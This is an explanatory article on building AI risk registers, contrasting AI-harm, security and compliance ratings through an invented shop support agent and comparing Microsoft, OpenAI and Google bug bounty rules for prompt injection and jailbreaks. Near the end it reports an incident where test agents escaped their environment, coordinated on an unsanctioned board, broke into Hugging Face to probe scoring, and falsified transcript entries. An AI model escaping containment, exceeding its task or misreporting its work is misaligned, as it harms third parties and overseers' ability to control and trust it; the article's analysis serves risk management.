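# Risk Registers for AI Systems: Separate Severity Ratings, Composite Scores and Release Tiers

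## What is an AI risk register, and what do its ratings measure?

A risk register is a list in which an organisation records what could go wrong with a project or system, how bad each problem would be, who is responsible for it and what that person is doing about it. An AI risk register is the same kind of list for an AI system. It is usually a spreadsheet with one row, or entry, per risk. Managers use the register and its numerical ratings to decide which problems to fix first and whether a product is ready for release.

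The ratings in a risk register can measure different things. A "4" might stand for how much harm a fault would do, how likely the harm is, how much an attacker could gain from the fault, or how soon someone should deal with it. Registers often don't distinguish between these, so two people can both rate a fault 4 and mean different things.

In an invented example, an online shop is preparing to release a customer-support agent, a language model that can act on the shop's systems as well as talk. It will answer chats and emails, read customer accounts and issue refunds. The shop's team has listed five things that could go wrong. The first is that the agent tells customers to mix cleaning products that give off toxic gas when combined.

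### What an entry contains

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes guidance on managing technical risk, includes a register template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Each row has an identifier, a priority, a description, a category, a likelihood, an impact, a rating that combines those two, three columns for the response (type, cost and description), an owner and a status. The dates of the last and next assessments go in a separate, longer record for each risk, which keeps the register short enough to read. The template is for cybersecurity, but Quinn, Ivy and colleagues write in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) that a similar one could be used for any type of risk.

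An AI register benefits from two further fields, which NIST's template leaves inside the description: the cause, and the people harmed. The second matters because, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) points out, the communities that an AI system may harm do not always use it themselves. The shop's first entry might look like this:

| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Description | The agent tells a customer to mix cleaning products that give off toxic gas |
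| Cause | The model answers household questions from its general training, and nothing checks the answer |
| People harmed | The customer and anyone else in the room |
| Ratings | 5 out of 5 for harm to people, 1 for security, 2 for compliance |
| Owner | The product manager for the support agent |
| Treatment | Block advice on mixing chemicals, and test the block |
| Status | Open |
| Review date | Before release, then at every change of model |

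*The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's general guidance on risk management, describes a risk by its cause, the event and its consequence. It also warns against two common mistakes. One is to enter a consequence as if it were the risk ("a customer is poisoned"), which leaves the owner with nothing to fix. The other is to negate an objective ("the agent fails to give safe advice"), which could describe almost any fault.

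### The UK government's toolkit

The best example of a real register built around AI is the *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, which the UK government published on 8 September 2026 for public-sector teams that design, buy or run AI products. It consists of guidance, a long list of questions for finding risks, a workbook for recording each risk with its assessment and treatment, and a dashboard. A team may keep its existing register instead, as long as people can see and update the risks, mitigations and owners in it.

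The toolkit has nine categories of risk: financial, legal and regulatory compliance, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress (whether people can challenge an output and get a wrong put right), technical robustness, security, and risks to people and the environment. The shop's gas entry would go under the last category.

The toolkit also has four kinds of treatment. A team can avoid a risk by not doing the activity, limit it with safeguards, transfer it to somebody better placed to handle it, or accept it. One suggested treatment for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) is a policy that end users check AI-generated content for accuracy, which the toolkit classes as transference. That may be reasonable when the end user is a trained official, but when the end user is a shop's customer, it leaves the checking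 to the person whom a wrong answer would hurt.

Before choosing a treatment, the team compares the risk with the organisation's risk appetite, which is the broad amount and type of risk that senior leaders will accept in pursuit of their objectives. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has five levels of appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager). A department picks a level for each of the nine categories, so it can be averse to legal risk but open to technical risk. A department averse to legal risk takes on no AI project with any chance of a legal challenge, even a challenge that would very probably fail. An eager one will accept a high chance of losing in court if the benefits are exceptional.

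The wording for risks to people is odd because "averse" is less strict than the next level, "minimal". "Averse" rules out only projects with a high chance of repercussions for someone's physical or mental well-being, while "minimal" requires that the chance be low, the project essential and the safeguards significant. This is probably a drafting slip, and the government tells departments to adapt the examples. But a department that copied the table unchanged and chose "averse" throughout would have a stricter rule against lawsuits than against injuries.

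This kind of risk appetite has a separate limit for each category, so a team can apply it only if the register still shows which category each rating belongs to.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and priority

Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The toolkit calls this "impact" and rates it from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), while *The Orange Book Management of Risk* calls it "consequence". Most faults can have several outcomes. Some customers who follow the agent's cleaning advice will smell something sharp and open a window, while others will end up in hospital. The Orange Book bases the rating on the worst case that is still credible, which here is hospital or worse. The toolkit allows that method too, but it also allows a team to weight the possible outcomes and combine them, which would give the gas entry a lower rating because the milder outcomes would count as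 well.

A larger gap is that the toolkit's scoring table has no line for physical injury. The table covers impacts on the business, staff, service users and reputation, and its column for service users lists delays, complaints, costs, trust, satisfaction and fairness. A team scoring the gas entry would have to go by the complaints and press coverage that follow a poisoning, or ask experts for a sensible score instead, as the guidance recommends for impacts that nobody can quantify. The omission is strange because the toolkit's own questions include whether the system could affect someone's physical well-being, so a team can identify the risk but has no scale for rating it.

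Likelihood is how probable the harm is, and a team should judge it separately from how bad the harm would be. The toolkit's levels are below 5%, 5 to 20%, 20 to 50%, 50 to 80%, and above 80%. Since AI projects seldom have much historical data, it recommends combining past data with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials in a safe setting. It doesn't specify whether to measure likelihood per conversation, per year or by some other unit. For a system that talks to the public all day, that choice can move an entry from one end of the scale to the other. Suppose the shop's agent gives the dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations and has a million conversations a year. The likelihood is far below 5% for a single conversation but well above 80% for a year. NIST recommends using one consistent time frame for the whole register.

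Risk, in the strict sense, takes in both. NIST defines it as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. A "high risk" in this sense may be a disaster that is fairly unlikely or a nuisance that happens daily, and the phrase alone does not settle which. (The definition belongs to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the institute is now revising. A White House plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so the definition of risk was not the target.)

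The Orange Book uses an older and more general definition of risk, the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The difference from NIST's definition matters for AI because the objectives are usually the organisation's own, so a register based on the Orange Book covers harm to a customer only to the extent that the organisation has made the customer's safety one of its aims. NIST lists individuals, groups and communities first among those who can suffer harm, followed by organisations, society, the environment and the planet.

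A composite score is a single number or grade calculated from several ratings. The toolkit's "risk score" and the column NIST calls "exposure" are both composites of likelihood and impact. An organisation can also combine several kinds of severity into one score, which is more contentious.

The ratings that go into these scores are nearly always on an ordinal scale, one that gives an order (4 is worse than 3) but not the size of the steps. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* happens to show how uneven the steps can be, because it attaches money to them:

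| Impact level | Financial loss to the organisation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Less than £10,000 |
| 2 | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | More than £1 million |

A level 4 loss is four to a hundred times as large as a level 2 loss, so the levels are not proportional to the size of the loss. Level 5 has no upper limit. The bands also depend on who bears the loss. A loss of £15,000 is level 2 when the department bears it and level 3 when citizens do. That seems defensible, but it is a judgement about whose losses count for more, and nobody could infer it from the rating alone.

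Priority is the order in which people should deal with the entries. It depends on more than the size of the risk, so NIST gives it a separate column and lists the likely benefit of a response among the factors to weigh. A modest risk with a ten-minute fix may reasonably go first. But severity can outweigh the other factors. Where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says that development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risk.

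Each of these ratings can describe inherent risk, which is the risk before safeguards, or residual risk, which is the risk that remains once they are in place. NIST mostly uses "current risk" instead, because an organisation has nearly always taken some small steps already. Readers need to know which version a register uses, because safeguards do not affect every rating alike. A filter that catches most advice about mixing chemicals makes a poisoning less likely, but the gas from any recipe that slips through is just as toxic, so the severity stays the same. A cap on the size of refunds reduces severity instead, because the agent may make as many mistakes as before but each one costs less.

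### Three ratings for the shop's agent

"How bad would it be?" still leaves open what kind of bad. Three answers matter for an AI product, and each gets a rating:

- AI severity is how much harm the system's own behaviour or output could do to people, whether or not anyone attacks it.
- Security severity is how much an attacker could gain or damage by exploiting a flaw.
- The compliance rating is how seriously a risk would breach a law, a contract or an internal policy.

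None of the three includes likelihood. The shop's team rates each entry from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, based on the agent as it stands before any further fixes.

| Entry | What could go wrong | AI severity | Security | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The agent tells customers to mix cleaning products that give off toxic gas | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Text hidden in an email lets an outsider read another customer's orders | 2 | 5 | 4 |
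| C | The shop keeps chat logs for longer than its privacy notice promises | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| D | The agent grants improper refunds to customers who insist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | A planned purchasing feature could commit customers to orders they did not want | not rated | not rated | not rated |

Entry A gets a 5 for AI severity because the gas can kill. Its security rating is 1 because the fault needs no attacker and gives an attacker nothing to steal. Its compliance rating is 2 because the agent broke the shop's own policy of keeping to orders and refunds. This rating covers only the broken rule, since the injury is already counted under AI severity.

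Entry B is a prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. Its security rating is 5 because an outsider can reach other people's data just by sending an email. Its AI severity rating is 2 because a stranger learning what someone bought invades that person's privacy but usually doesn't injure them or cost them money. Its compliance rating is 4 because exposing personal data seriously breaches data-protection duties, but this happens only if somebody attacks.

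Entry C is rated 5 for compliance because the shop breaks a written promise to every customer who has used the chat, even if no attacker is involved. AI severity is 1 because the agent itself does nothing to anyone, and security is 2 because the old logs somewhat increase what an intruder could take.

Entry D gets the middle rating, 3, for AI severity, security and compliance. Its AI severity is 3 because the shop's owners lose money and customers who ask politely are treated worse than those who push. Its security rating is 3 because a fraudster can exploit the weakness simply by persisting, but gains no more than the refunds. Its compliance rating is 3 because the payments break the shop's refund policy and financial controls without clearly breaking a law. The kinds of harm are harder to separate in D than in any other entry, since an angry customer who sincerely believes in the claim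 and a practised fraudster may type the same words.

Entry E has no ratings because the feature does not exist yet. Its severity would depend on choices the shop has not made, such as whether a customer must confirm each order and how easily they can cancel. The feature need not delay the present release, and some release-tier schemes have a category for risks of this sort. NIST makes the general point that being unable to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is either high or low. If the cells contained a 1 instead of being blank, readers would assume that someone had assessed the risk.

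## How do Microsoft, OpenAI and Google separate AI harms from security flaws?

Large AI companies seldom publish their risk registers, so outsiders can't check whether Microsoft, OpenAI or Google rates AI severity separately from security severity, as the shop does. The companies do publish rules for people who report faults, often through a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for what they find. Staff use these rules to sort reports and decide which ones earn money. The rules are much narrower than a risk register, since they cover only problems that an outsider can discover and report, and they don't name owners or review dates for individual risks.

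Microsoft, OpenAI and Google all handle a model's harmful answers separately from security flaws. They classify some other problems differently, especially attacks that trick an AI agent into harming its own user.

### Microsoft

Microsoft publishes a guide to how its Security Response Center grades reports about AI products. Engineers call a guide of this kind a bug bar. The first part covers security flaws, which it grades as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low according to what an attacker could achieve. Some of the rows are:

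| Flaw | What the attacker achieves | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection, no click needed | Steals another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Critical |
| Prompt injection, victim must click | The same | Important |
| Model theft | Copies a confidential model by questioning it | Critical |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |

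For the last two rows, the grade depends on how sensitive the information is. Model theft falls to Low if the model is already public, and so does membership inference if the training data was not confidential. The Security Response Center also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so the grade includes something the shop would count as likelihood. For example, the same data theft drops from Critical to Important if the victim has to click on something first.

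The shop's entry B, in which text hidden in an email exposes another customer's orders, would be Critical on this scale if the agent reads incoming email without anyone clicking.

The second part lists eleven categories of what Microsoft calls content-related issues, including self-harm, hate speech, fairness, inappropriate language, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft gives these reports no severity rating "at this stage" and marks them only as in scope or out of scope for investigation. To decide which, it considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was already available and how the user interacted with the model.

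Under this arrangement, an answer revealing how to make a chemical weapon can get the same label as an answer full of swear words. Microsoft's staff presumably treat the weapon answer more urgently, and they may have an internal severity scale. But Microsoft publishes no severity rating that a researcher reporting that answer could expect or cite, whereas it does publish a rating of Moderate for a flaw that lets someone show a confidential record was in a training set.

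The shop's gas entry would be hard to place in any category. The weapons category is for harmful uses and for information that is hard to find, and the category for false information requires an intent to deceive. The nearest fit is self-harm, which includes content that encourages behaviour likely to injure someone, but the entry could be rated "in scope" at most. Entry A, which covers a potentially fatal harm, would therefore have no severity grade, although entry B would have one.

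Microsoft developed this split by starting with security and adding content later. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) extended Microsoft's existing bug bar with a supplement on attacks against machine-learning systems. The research behind it also covered accidental failures, but the supplement included only malicious ones. In one of its nine threats, which could easily kill someone, an attacker shines coloured light on a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. The supplement would not have covered a car that missed the sign without an attack.

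In 2023, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three categories of flaw: manipulating a model's answers, tampering with a model during training, and inferring confidential information from a model. Microsoft rated a manipulated answer as more severe if other people saw it or if it influenced decisions about them. If only the attacker saw the answer, the problem was out of scope, and Microsoft asked researchers to use the product's ordinary feedback channel.

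That rule makes sense for security, since people who trick a chatbot into insulting them have harmed nobody else. It works badly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules. The person who asked for the forbidden answer is usually the one who sees it, but an answer such as a weapon recipe puts other people at risk. The current list of content categories fills some of this gap but does not include grades.

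Microsoft has also changed what it counts as a security vulnerability. In 2023 it included extracting a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model), but it now says this is not a vulnerability.

The severity grade also determines payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which the company last revised in October 2026, offers $100 to $30,000 for flaws graded Moderate or above. Manipulating a model's answers, the category that includes prompt injection, earns at most $8,000. Content-related issues typically earn nothing. Researchers can still send them through the same portal, where they must choose "AI derived harm" in a field headed "Security Impact".

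### OpenAI

OpenAI has two public programmes. The older one, the Security Bug Bounty, pays researchers who report conventional flaws in the company's software. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with what a model says, unless they also have a security impact that staff can verify directly. OpenAI says it excludes them because they are not separate bugs with direct fixes. Researchers have to report them on a different form.

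OpenAI (2026) launched the second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, on 25 March. It accepts reports of problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. These include AI agents that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account controls such as bans and checks against automated use. The last two mainly protect OpenAI and its platform, so the programme is less about harm to people than its name suggests.

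OpenAI also treats jailbreaks as out of scope, but it may make an exception, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. A report like the shop's gas entry could qualify only under this exception. It might do so, because blocking advice on mixing chemicals is a specific fix.

When an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak that user's data, Microsoft treats the prompt injection as a security flaw, while OpenAI lists it under safety. However, OpenAI says that flaws giving users access to data beyond their permissions belong in its security programme. The shop's entry B fits both of OpenAI's descriptions. To handle such overlaps, OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports and move them between the two programmes, depending on scope and on which team owns the problem, so researchers don't have to guess the right category.

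OpenAI's maximum reward is far higher for security flaws than for safety problems. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety programme pays at most $7,500, for a severe and consistently reproducible problem reported with clear steps for reducing it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its reward ranges for medium, high and critical security flaws in November and added bonuses. The maximum for an exceptional critical finding is still $100,000 before bonuses, but bonuses can now bring the total to $172,000.

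These amounts are a poor guide to how much harm OpenAI thinks each kind of problem does, because a company may also pay more for a flaw that is hard to find or that criminals would pay well for. OpenAI also pays for some harmful content outside its two public programmes. Its public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but in July OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a private programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards across a set of biological-risk questions. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

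To qualify for the safety programme, a prompt injection that hijacks someone's agent must work at least 50% of the time. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a threshold like this probably helps staff confirm reports, but it excludes attacks that could still be dangerous. For example, if an attack works one time in five and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends five emails has about a 67% chance of at least one success, and sending emails costs almost nothing.

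The 50% figure applies only to hijacked agents, but the top reward also requires consistent reproduction, which is a problem for rare failures in ordinary use. If the shop agent gave toxic advice once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher would struggle to reproduce it, yet a busy agent would still give it several times a year. Reproducing a fault helps confirm that it is real, but reproducibility is a poor measure of how much harm the fault will do.

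### Google

Google has gone furthest in combining different kinds of problem. Before October 2025 it handled AI abuse through a separate programme. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs fixing, an abuse risk often comes with a feature that the company wants to keep. The shop's entry D is roughly an abuse risk, because the shop wants its agent to give refunds, but not to everyone who keeps asking.

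*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announces Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which covers AI abuse and security under one set of rules. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes a single reward table and a single review panel for both. If a problem qualifies as both abuse and a security flaw, the panel pays the higher reward.

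The reward depends on what the attack does and which product it affects. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product such as Google Search and up to $15,000 for a standard one such as AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. Reporting one that leaks sensitive data earns up to $15,000 for either type of product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that multipliers can bring a single reward to $30,000.

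Google leaves jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues out of the programme. It asks people to report harmful content through the feedback function in each product, which records details such as the model version. The programme does pay for reports of stolen data and altered accounts, which are common aims of a prompt injection, so Google seems to focus on the damage rather than the technique. This makes the exclusion of prompt injection less strict in practice.

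Google separates AI harms from security flaws less fully than Microsoft and OpenAI do. Its programme combines abuse with security, but both usually involve someone misusing the product. Harmful answers to ordinary users, such as the shop agent's cleaning advice, still go elsewhere.

Google also avoids a common problem with combined ratings, where a low rating pulls down a high one, by paying the higher of the two rewards. If a flaw would earn $5,000 as abuse and $15,000 as a security problem, Google would pay $15,000, while an average would be only $10,000. This method still loses some information, because the final amount does not show which kind of problem determined it, and a flaw that is serious on both counts earns no more than a flaw that is serious on one.

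### Who decides how severe a report is?

In all of these programmes, the company that made the product also judges how serious a reported fault is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They write that AI labs listen to outside researchers but contest the severity of their findings, set their own timelines for updating safeguards and don't guarantee action. Gleave has unusually good access because he runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release.

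Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that the labs often grade jailbreaks by criteria researchers can't see, and that a flaw that one company gives its top grade might hardly interest another. They think companies have a reason to grade low, because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. This seems plausible, but the essay describes no specific dispute over a grade, so it is hard to tell how often companies have graded too low. Researchers also have an incentive to grade high, since a more severe finding brings them more money and credit.

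Their evidence about reporting channels is more concrete. Google's feedback function let them label an answer as unsafe but not explain the method behind it, and Google did not acknowledge their report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper also emailed SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

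They want companies to publish criteria detailed enough for an independent expert to check a grade, and ideally to allow appeals to such an expert. Anthropic has published a severity scale of this kind with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, but it covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese account of a story by the news site BleepingComputer, describes a related dispute between Microsoft and a researcher whose security reports about its Copilot assistant the company had turned down. One report described a way to upload forbidden file types by encoding the files as text. Microsoft answered that the reports fell outside its published criteria, partly because they showed no breach of a security boundary and no effect on anyone but the finder. One outside researcher agreed that the upload trick was a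 vulnerability, while others saw only weak input checking and thought it inappropriate to report each instance separately.

Microsoft's reply is reasonable for security flaws, because a researcher can read the criteria and argue about whether a report meets them. The same reply would not work for harmful content, because Microsoft publishes no severity grades for it.

OpenAI and Google have made more general commitments. In its security rules, OpenAI promises a detailed explanation to any researcher whose report it downgrades, but it alone makes the decision. It also promises to fix confirmed flaws "in a timely manner", without giving a number of days. Google similarly pledges in *Expanding Transparency* to fix flaws within a "sensible timeframe". It will also start publishing reports to its main reward programme that arrive after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, waiting at least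 30 days after each fix. Researchers will then see which flaws Google considered serious, but they will learn much less about disputed grades, because a report that Google has marked down is less likely to earn $10,000.

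## Why give AI severity a scale of its own?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google don't explain in their published rules why a risk register should have separate ratings. Separate ratings take more work, since the shop has to agree on three numbers for each entry instead of one. The extra work is worthwhile only if an AI severity rating measures something that the security and compliance ratings don't.

### Harm without an attacker

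Security teams traditionally protect the confidentiality of data (outsiders can't read it), its integrity (nobody can alter it without permission) and the availability of the system (it keeps working). The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used scale, rates software flaws by how easy they are to exploit and how much damage they do to each of these three properties.

The fault in the shop's gas entry does no damage of this kind, because nobody reads or changes any data and the agent is working normally when it gives the advice. Its impact on such a scale would be zero, although it can kill a customer. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounties, similarly argues in *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* that CVSS suits many security findings in AI products, but not AI safety.

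A security team could stretch "integrity" to include wrong answers. Then a wrong delivery date and wrong advice about chemicals would both be integrity failures, and the team would still need a way to show that only the chemical advice is dangerous. Version 4.0 of CVSS lets analysts record that exploiting a flaw could injure someone, as in an attack on an insulin pump, but it still requires a flaw that somebody could exploit.

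This argument is strongest for faults like entry A. For entry B, where an outsider reads another customer's orders, the security rating already covers most of what matters.

### Legal duties and harm

A compliance rating can't replace AI severity either, because a law may classify a system by where people use it rather than by how much harm a fault does. The EU AI Act defines its "high-risk" class this way. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the class includes systems for listed areas of use, such as recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It also includes AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

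Customer service is not a listed area, so the shop's agent would normally fall outside the class even though it can give fatal advice. Ranking job applicants is a listed use, so a program that does it is in the class even if its only known fault is minor, such as a misspelt greeting.

The start dates have little to do with severity. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The dates moved because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, not because anyone thought the systems had become safer.

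Legal 500 adds that a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose two recruitment tools reject good applicants for the same bad reason, but one went on sale in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the January tool would have to meet the duties from the start, even though the rejected applicants would be equally badly off.

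The shop's entry C, the old chat logs, is the opposite case, a clear breach that hurts almost nobody.

Laws reflect harm to some extent. Legislators chose the high-risk areas because mistakes there can deprive people of a job, a loan or their liberty, so a high-risk classification is a useful warning that a fault may matter. The shop's legal position would also change if the agent's advice injured a customer, because the customer could sue. But the shop needs to know how dangerous the advice is before anyone is injured.

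### Evidence and repairs

Teams often have to prove a fix for harmful behaviour differently from a fix for a security flaw. If a web form accepts a command that it should reject, an engineer can patch the form, send the command again and see it fail. With a language model, the team has to measure behaviour as a rate. If the shop's agent gives the toxic advice once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 ordinary conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure.

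The team could ask fewer questions by covering only cleaning, but it would have to guess how customers phrase their questions. It would also have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, because retraining changes many behaviours at once and could bring the fault back.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes a related distinction between safety and security assessments. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that safety assessments normally use probabilities, but that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a cyberattack from past data or a model. Security assessors therefore judge exploitability, meaning how readily someone could use a flaw. If a hired tester exploits a flaw, the FDA expects it to become easier for real attackers to exploit over the device's life. The shop agent's rate of toxic advice has no similar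 tendency to rise, because customers aren't trying to get toxic advice.

These differences don't by themselves justify a separate severity rating, because they concern likelihood and proof of repair more than how bad the harm would be. They are also less clear-cut than they first appear. Prompt injection is a security flaw, but it also succeeds at some rate, which is why OpenAI has its 50% threshold. The shop could limit the damage from entry D with a cap on refunds, which is ordinary code that an engineer can check. The differences are still a good reason to record, for each entry, what evidence would show that a fix has worked.

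### Who can judge?

A toxicologist knows what the gas does to someone in a small bathroom. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, knows what an outsider could reach through an email, and a lawyer knows what the shop has committed to in its privacy notice. If the register has only one severity number, either one expert rates risks they know little about, or all three negotiate a number that none of them would defend alone.

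Expertise may matter less than this suggests. *Asset Identification and Impact Rating* cites research in which people without security expertise who used catalogues produced results comparable to those of experts who had none. Its author, Bühl, works for a company that sells software for this kind of analysis. The shop could also write a catalogue, with lines such as "advice that could kill someone: 5", but whoever wrote it would need to know which advice could kill someone.

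Separate ratings also let the shop see whose agreement it needs before release, and this benefit is harder to replace. The head of security shouldn't decide alone that some risk of poisoning is acceptable, and the product manager can't exempt the shop from data-protection law.

### Precedents in medical devices and cars

The FDA recommends that device makers assess safety risk and security risk separately and in parallel, because the possible harms and the factors to weigh may differ. It notes that a device with a high software risk may have a small cybersecurity risk because of its design, and that the reverse can be true. A simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but it needs more if it is on a network or is part of a system that controls something dangerous. The guidance isn't binding. Its security objectives also cover devices containing AI.

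The FDA wants manufacturers to keep the two assessments connected. They should explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment and check that a safeguard against one kind of risk doesn't create a risk of the other kind. The shop could easily make a similar mistake if it kept every conversation about chemicals so that staff could look for dangerous advice. Entry A would become easier to control, but entry C would get worse.

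Under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, carmakers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy impact of an attack separately, each as negligible, moderate, major or severe. *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* (Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson, 2021) compares the standard, which puts the road user first, with an older method called HEAVENS, which focused on the manufacturer. Road users include people who did not buy the car, such as the oncoming drivers blinded by a headlamp fault in one of the standard's own examples, which Bühl describes.

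HEAVENS also combined privacy and legal consequences in one category. The standard has a category for privacy alone, but a company can add one for legal consequences.

*Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (2026) applies the four ratings to two possible attacks:

| Attack | Safety | Financial | Operational | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interfering with braking or acceleration | Severe | Major | Moderate | Negligible |
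| Exposing personal data, including location | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |

Both attacks are rated "severe", but they endanger people in different ways and need different fixes. The study then uses the highest risk in any category as the overall risk.

The standard leaves companies enough freedom that their ratings can be hard to compare. *SoK* (2024), a study of attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars, notes that the standard deliberately sets no weights for the four categories. *SoK* rates only safety and operational impact, and adds a category for how precisely an attack hits its target. Bühl warns that if one analyst counts only harm to road users and another also counts a fleet owner's losses, their results aren't comparable, even though each analysis looks consistent on its own. The shop can avoid this by defining its three scales once and using them for every product.

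Neither precedent matches the shop's scales exactly. The FDA separates security from safety, but both assessments are largely about harm to patients. ISO/SAE 21434 separates kinds of harm, but only for attacks. Carmakers use another standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as brakes that fail by themselves, but *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the safety rating for an attack must also come from ISO 26262. This is the closest parallel to AI severity, because carmakers can rate an injury the same way whether an attacker or an ordinary fault caused it. These standards show that large industries can use separate ratings, but they don't prove that the ratings prevent injuries.

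### The Hugging Face break-in on three scales

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that it believed was isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

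OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents on the board impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal answers, and they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and METR describes those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified entries, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

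A company running similar tests might enter this risk in its register as "agents under test break into another company's systems". On the shop's scales, reasonable ratings might be 4 for AI severity, 5 for security and 4 for compliance.

The security rating is 5 because the intruders reached another company's servers. For Hugging Face, this was a break-in by outsiders, but for OpenAI, the attacker was its own system and the flaw was in its own test environment. A security team that listed only criminals and foreign governments as possible attackers would have missed the risk.

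AI severity is harder to rate. The known damage was to computer systems, not anyone's health, which might justify only a 2. But if the company rates the worst credible case, as the Orange Book recommends, the rating should be higher, because agents willing to break into one company might also break into a hospital. A 4 allows for that possibility without assuming the agents could have done as much damage there.

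The compliance rating is provisional because no court has ruled yet on California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public and is a public nuisance under state law. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company's lawyers would need to review the rating as the case develops.

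The lawsuit also shows how legal consequences can differ from harm. Part of it concerns what OpenAI told the public about safety, and those statements could have been misleading even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, and that it claims OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such incidents as one violation each, a defendant would owe $200,000, regardless of how much damage each incident did. The court may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change how it works.

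The security and AI severity ratings lead to different fixes. Closing the gap in the test environment would stop the agents from escaping the same way again, but they might still be willing to attack other systems when a task was too hard. Training them not to attack other systems would leave the gap open to human attackers. If the register had only a security rating, the company might close the gap, mark the risk as resolved and leave the agents' behaviour unchanged.

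### Overlaps, duplicated work and gaps between teams

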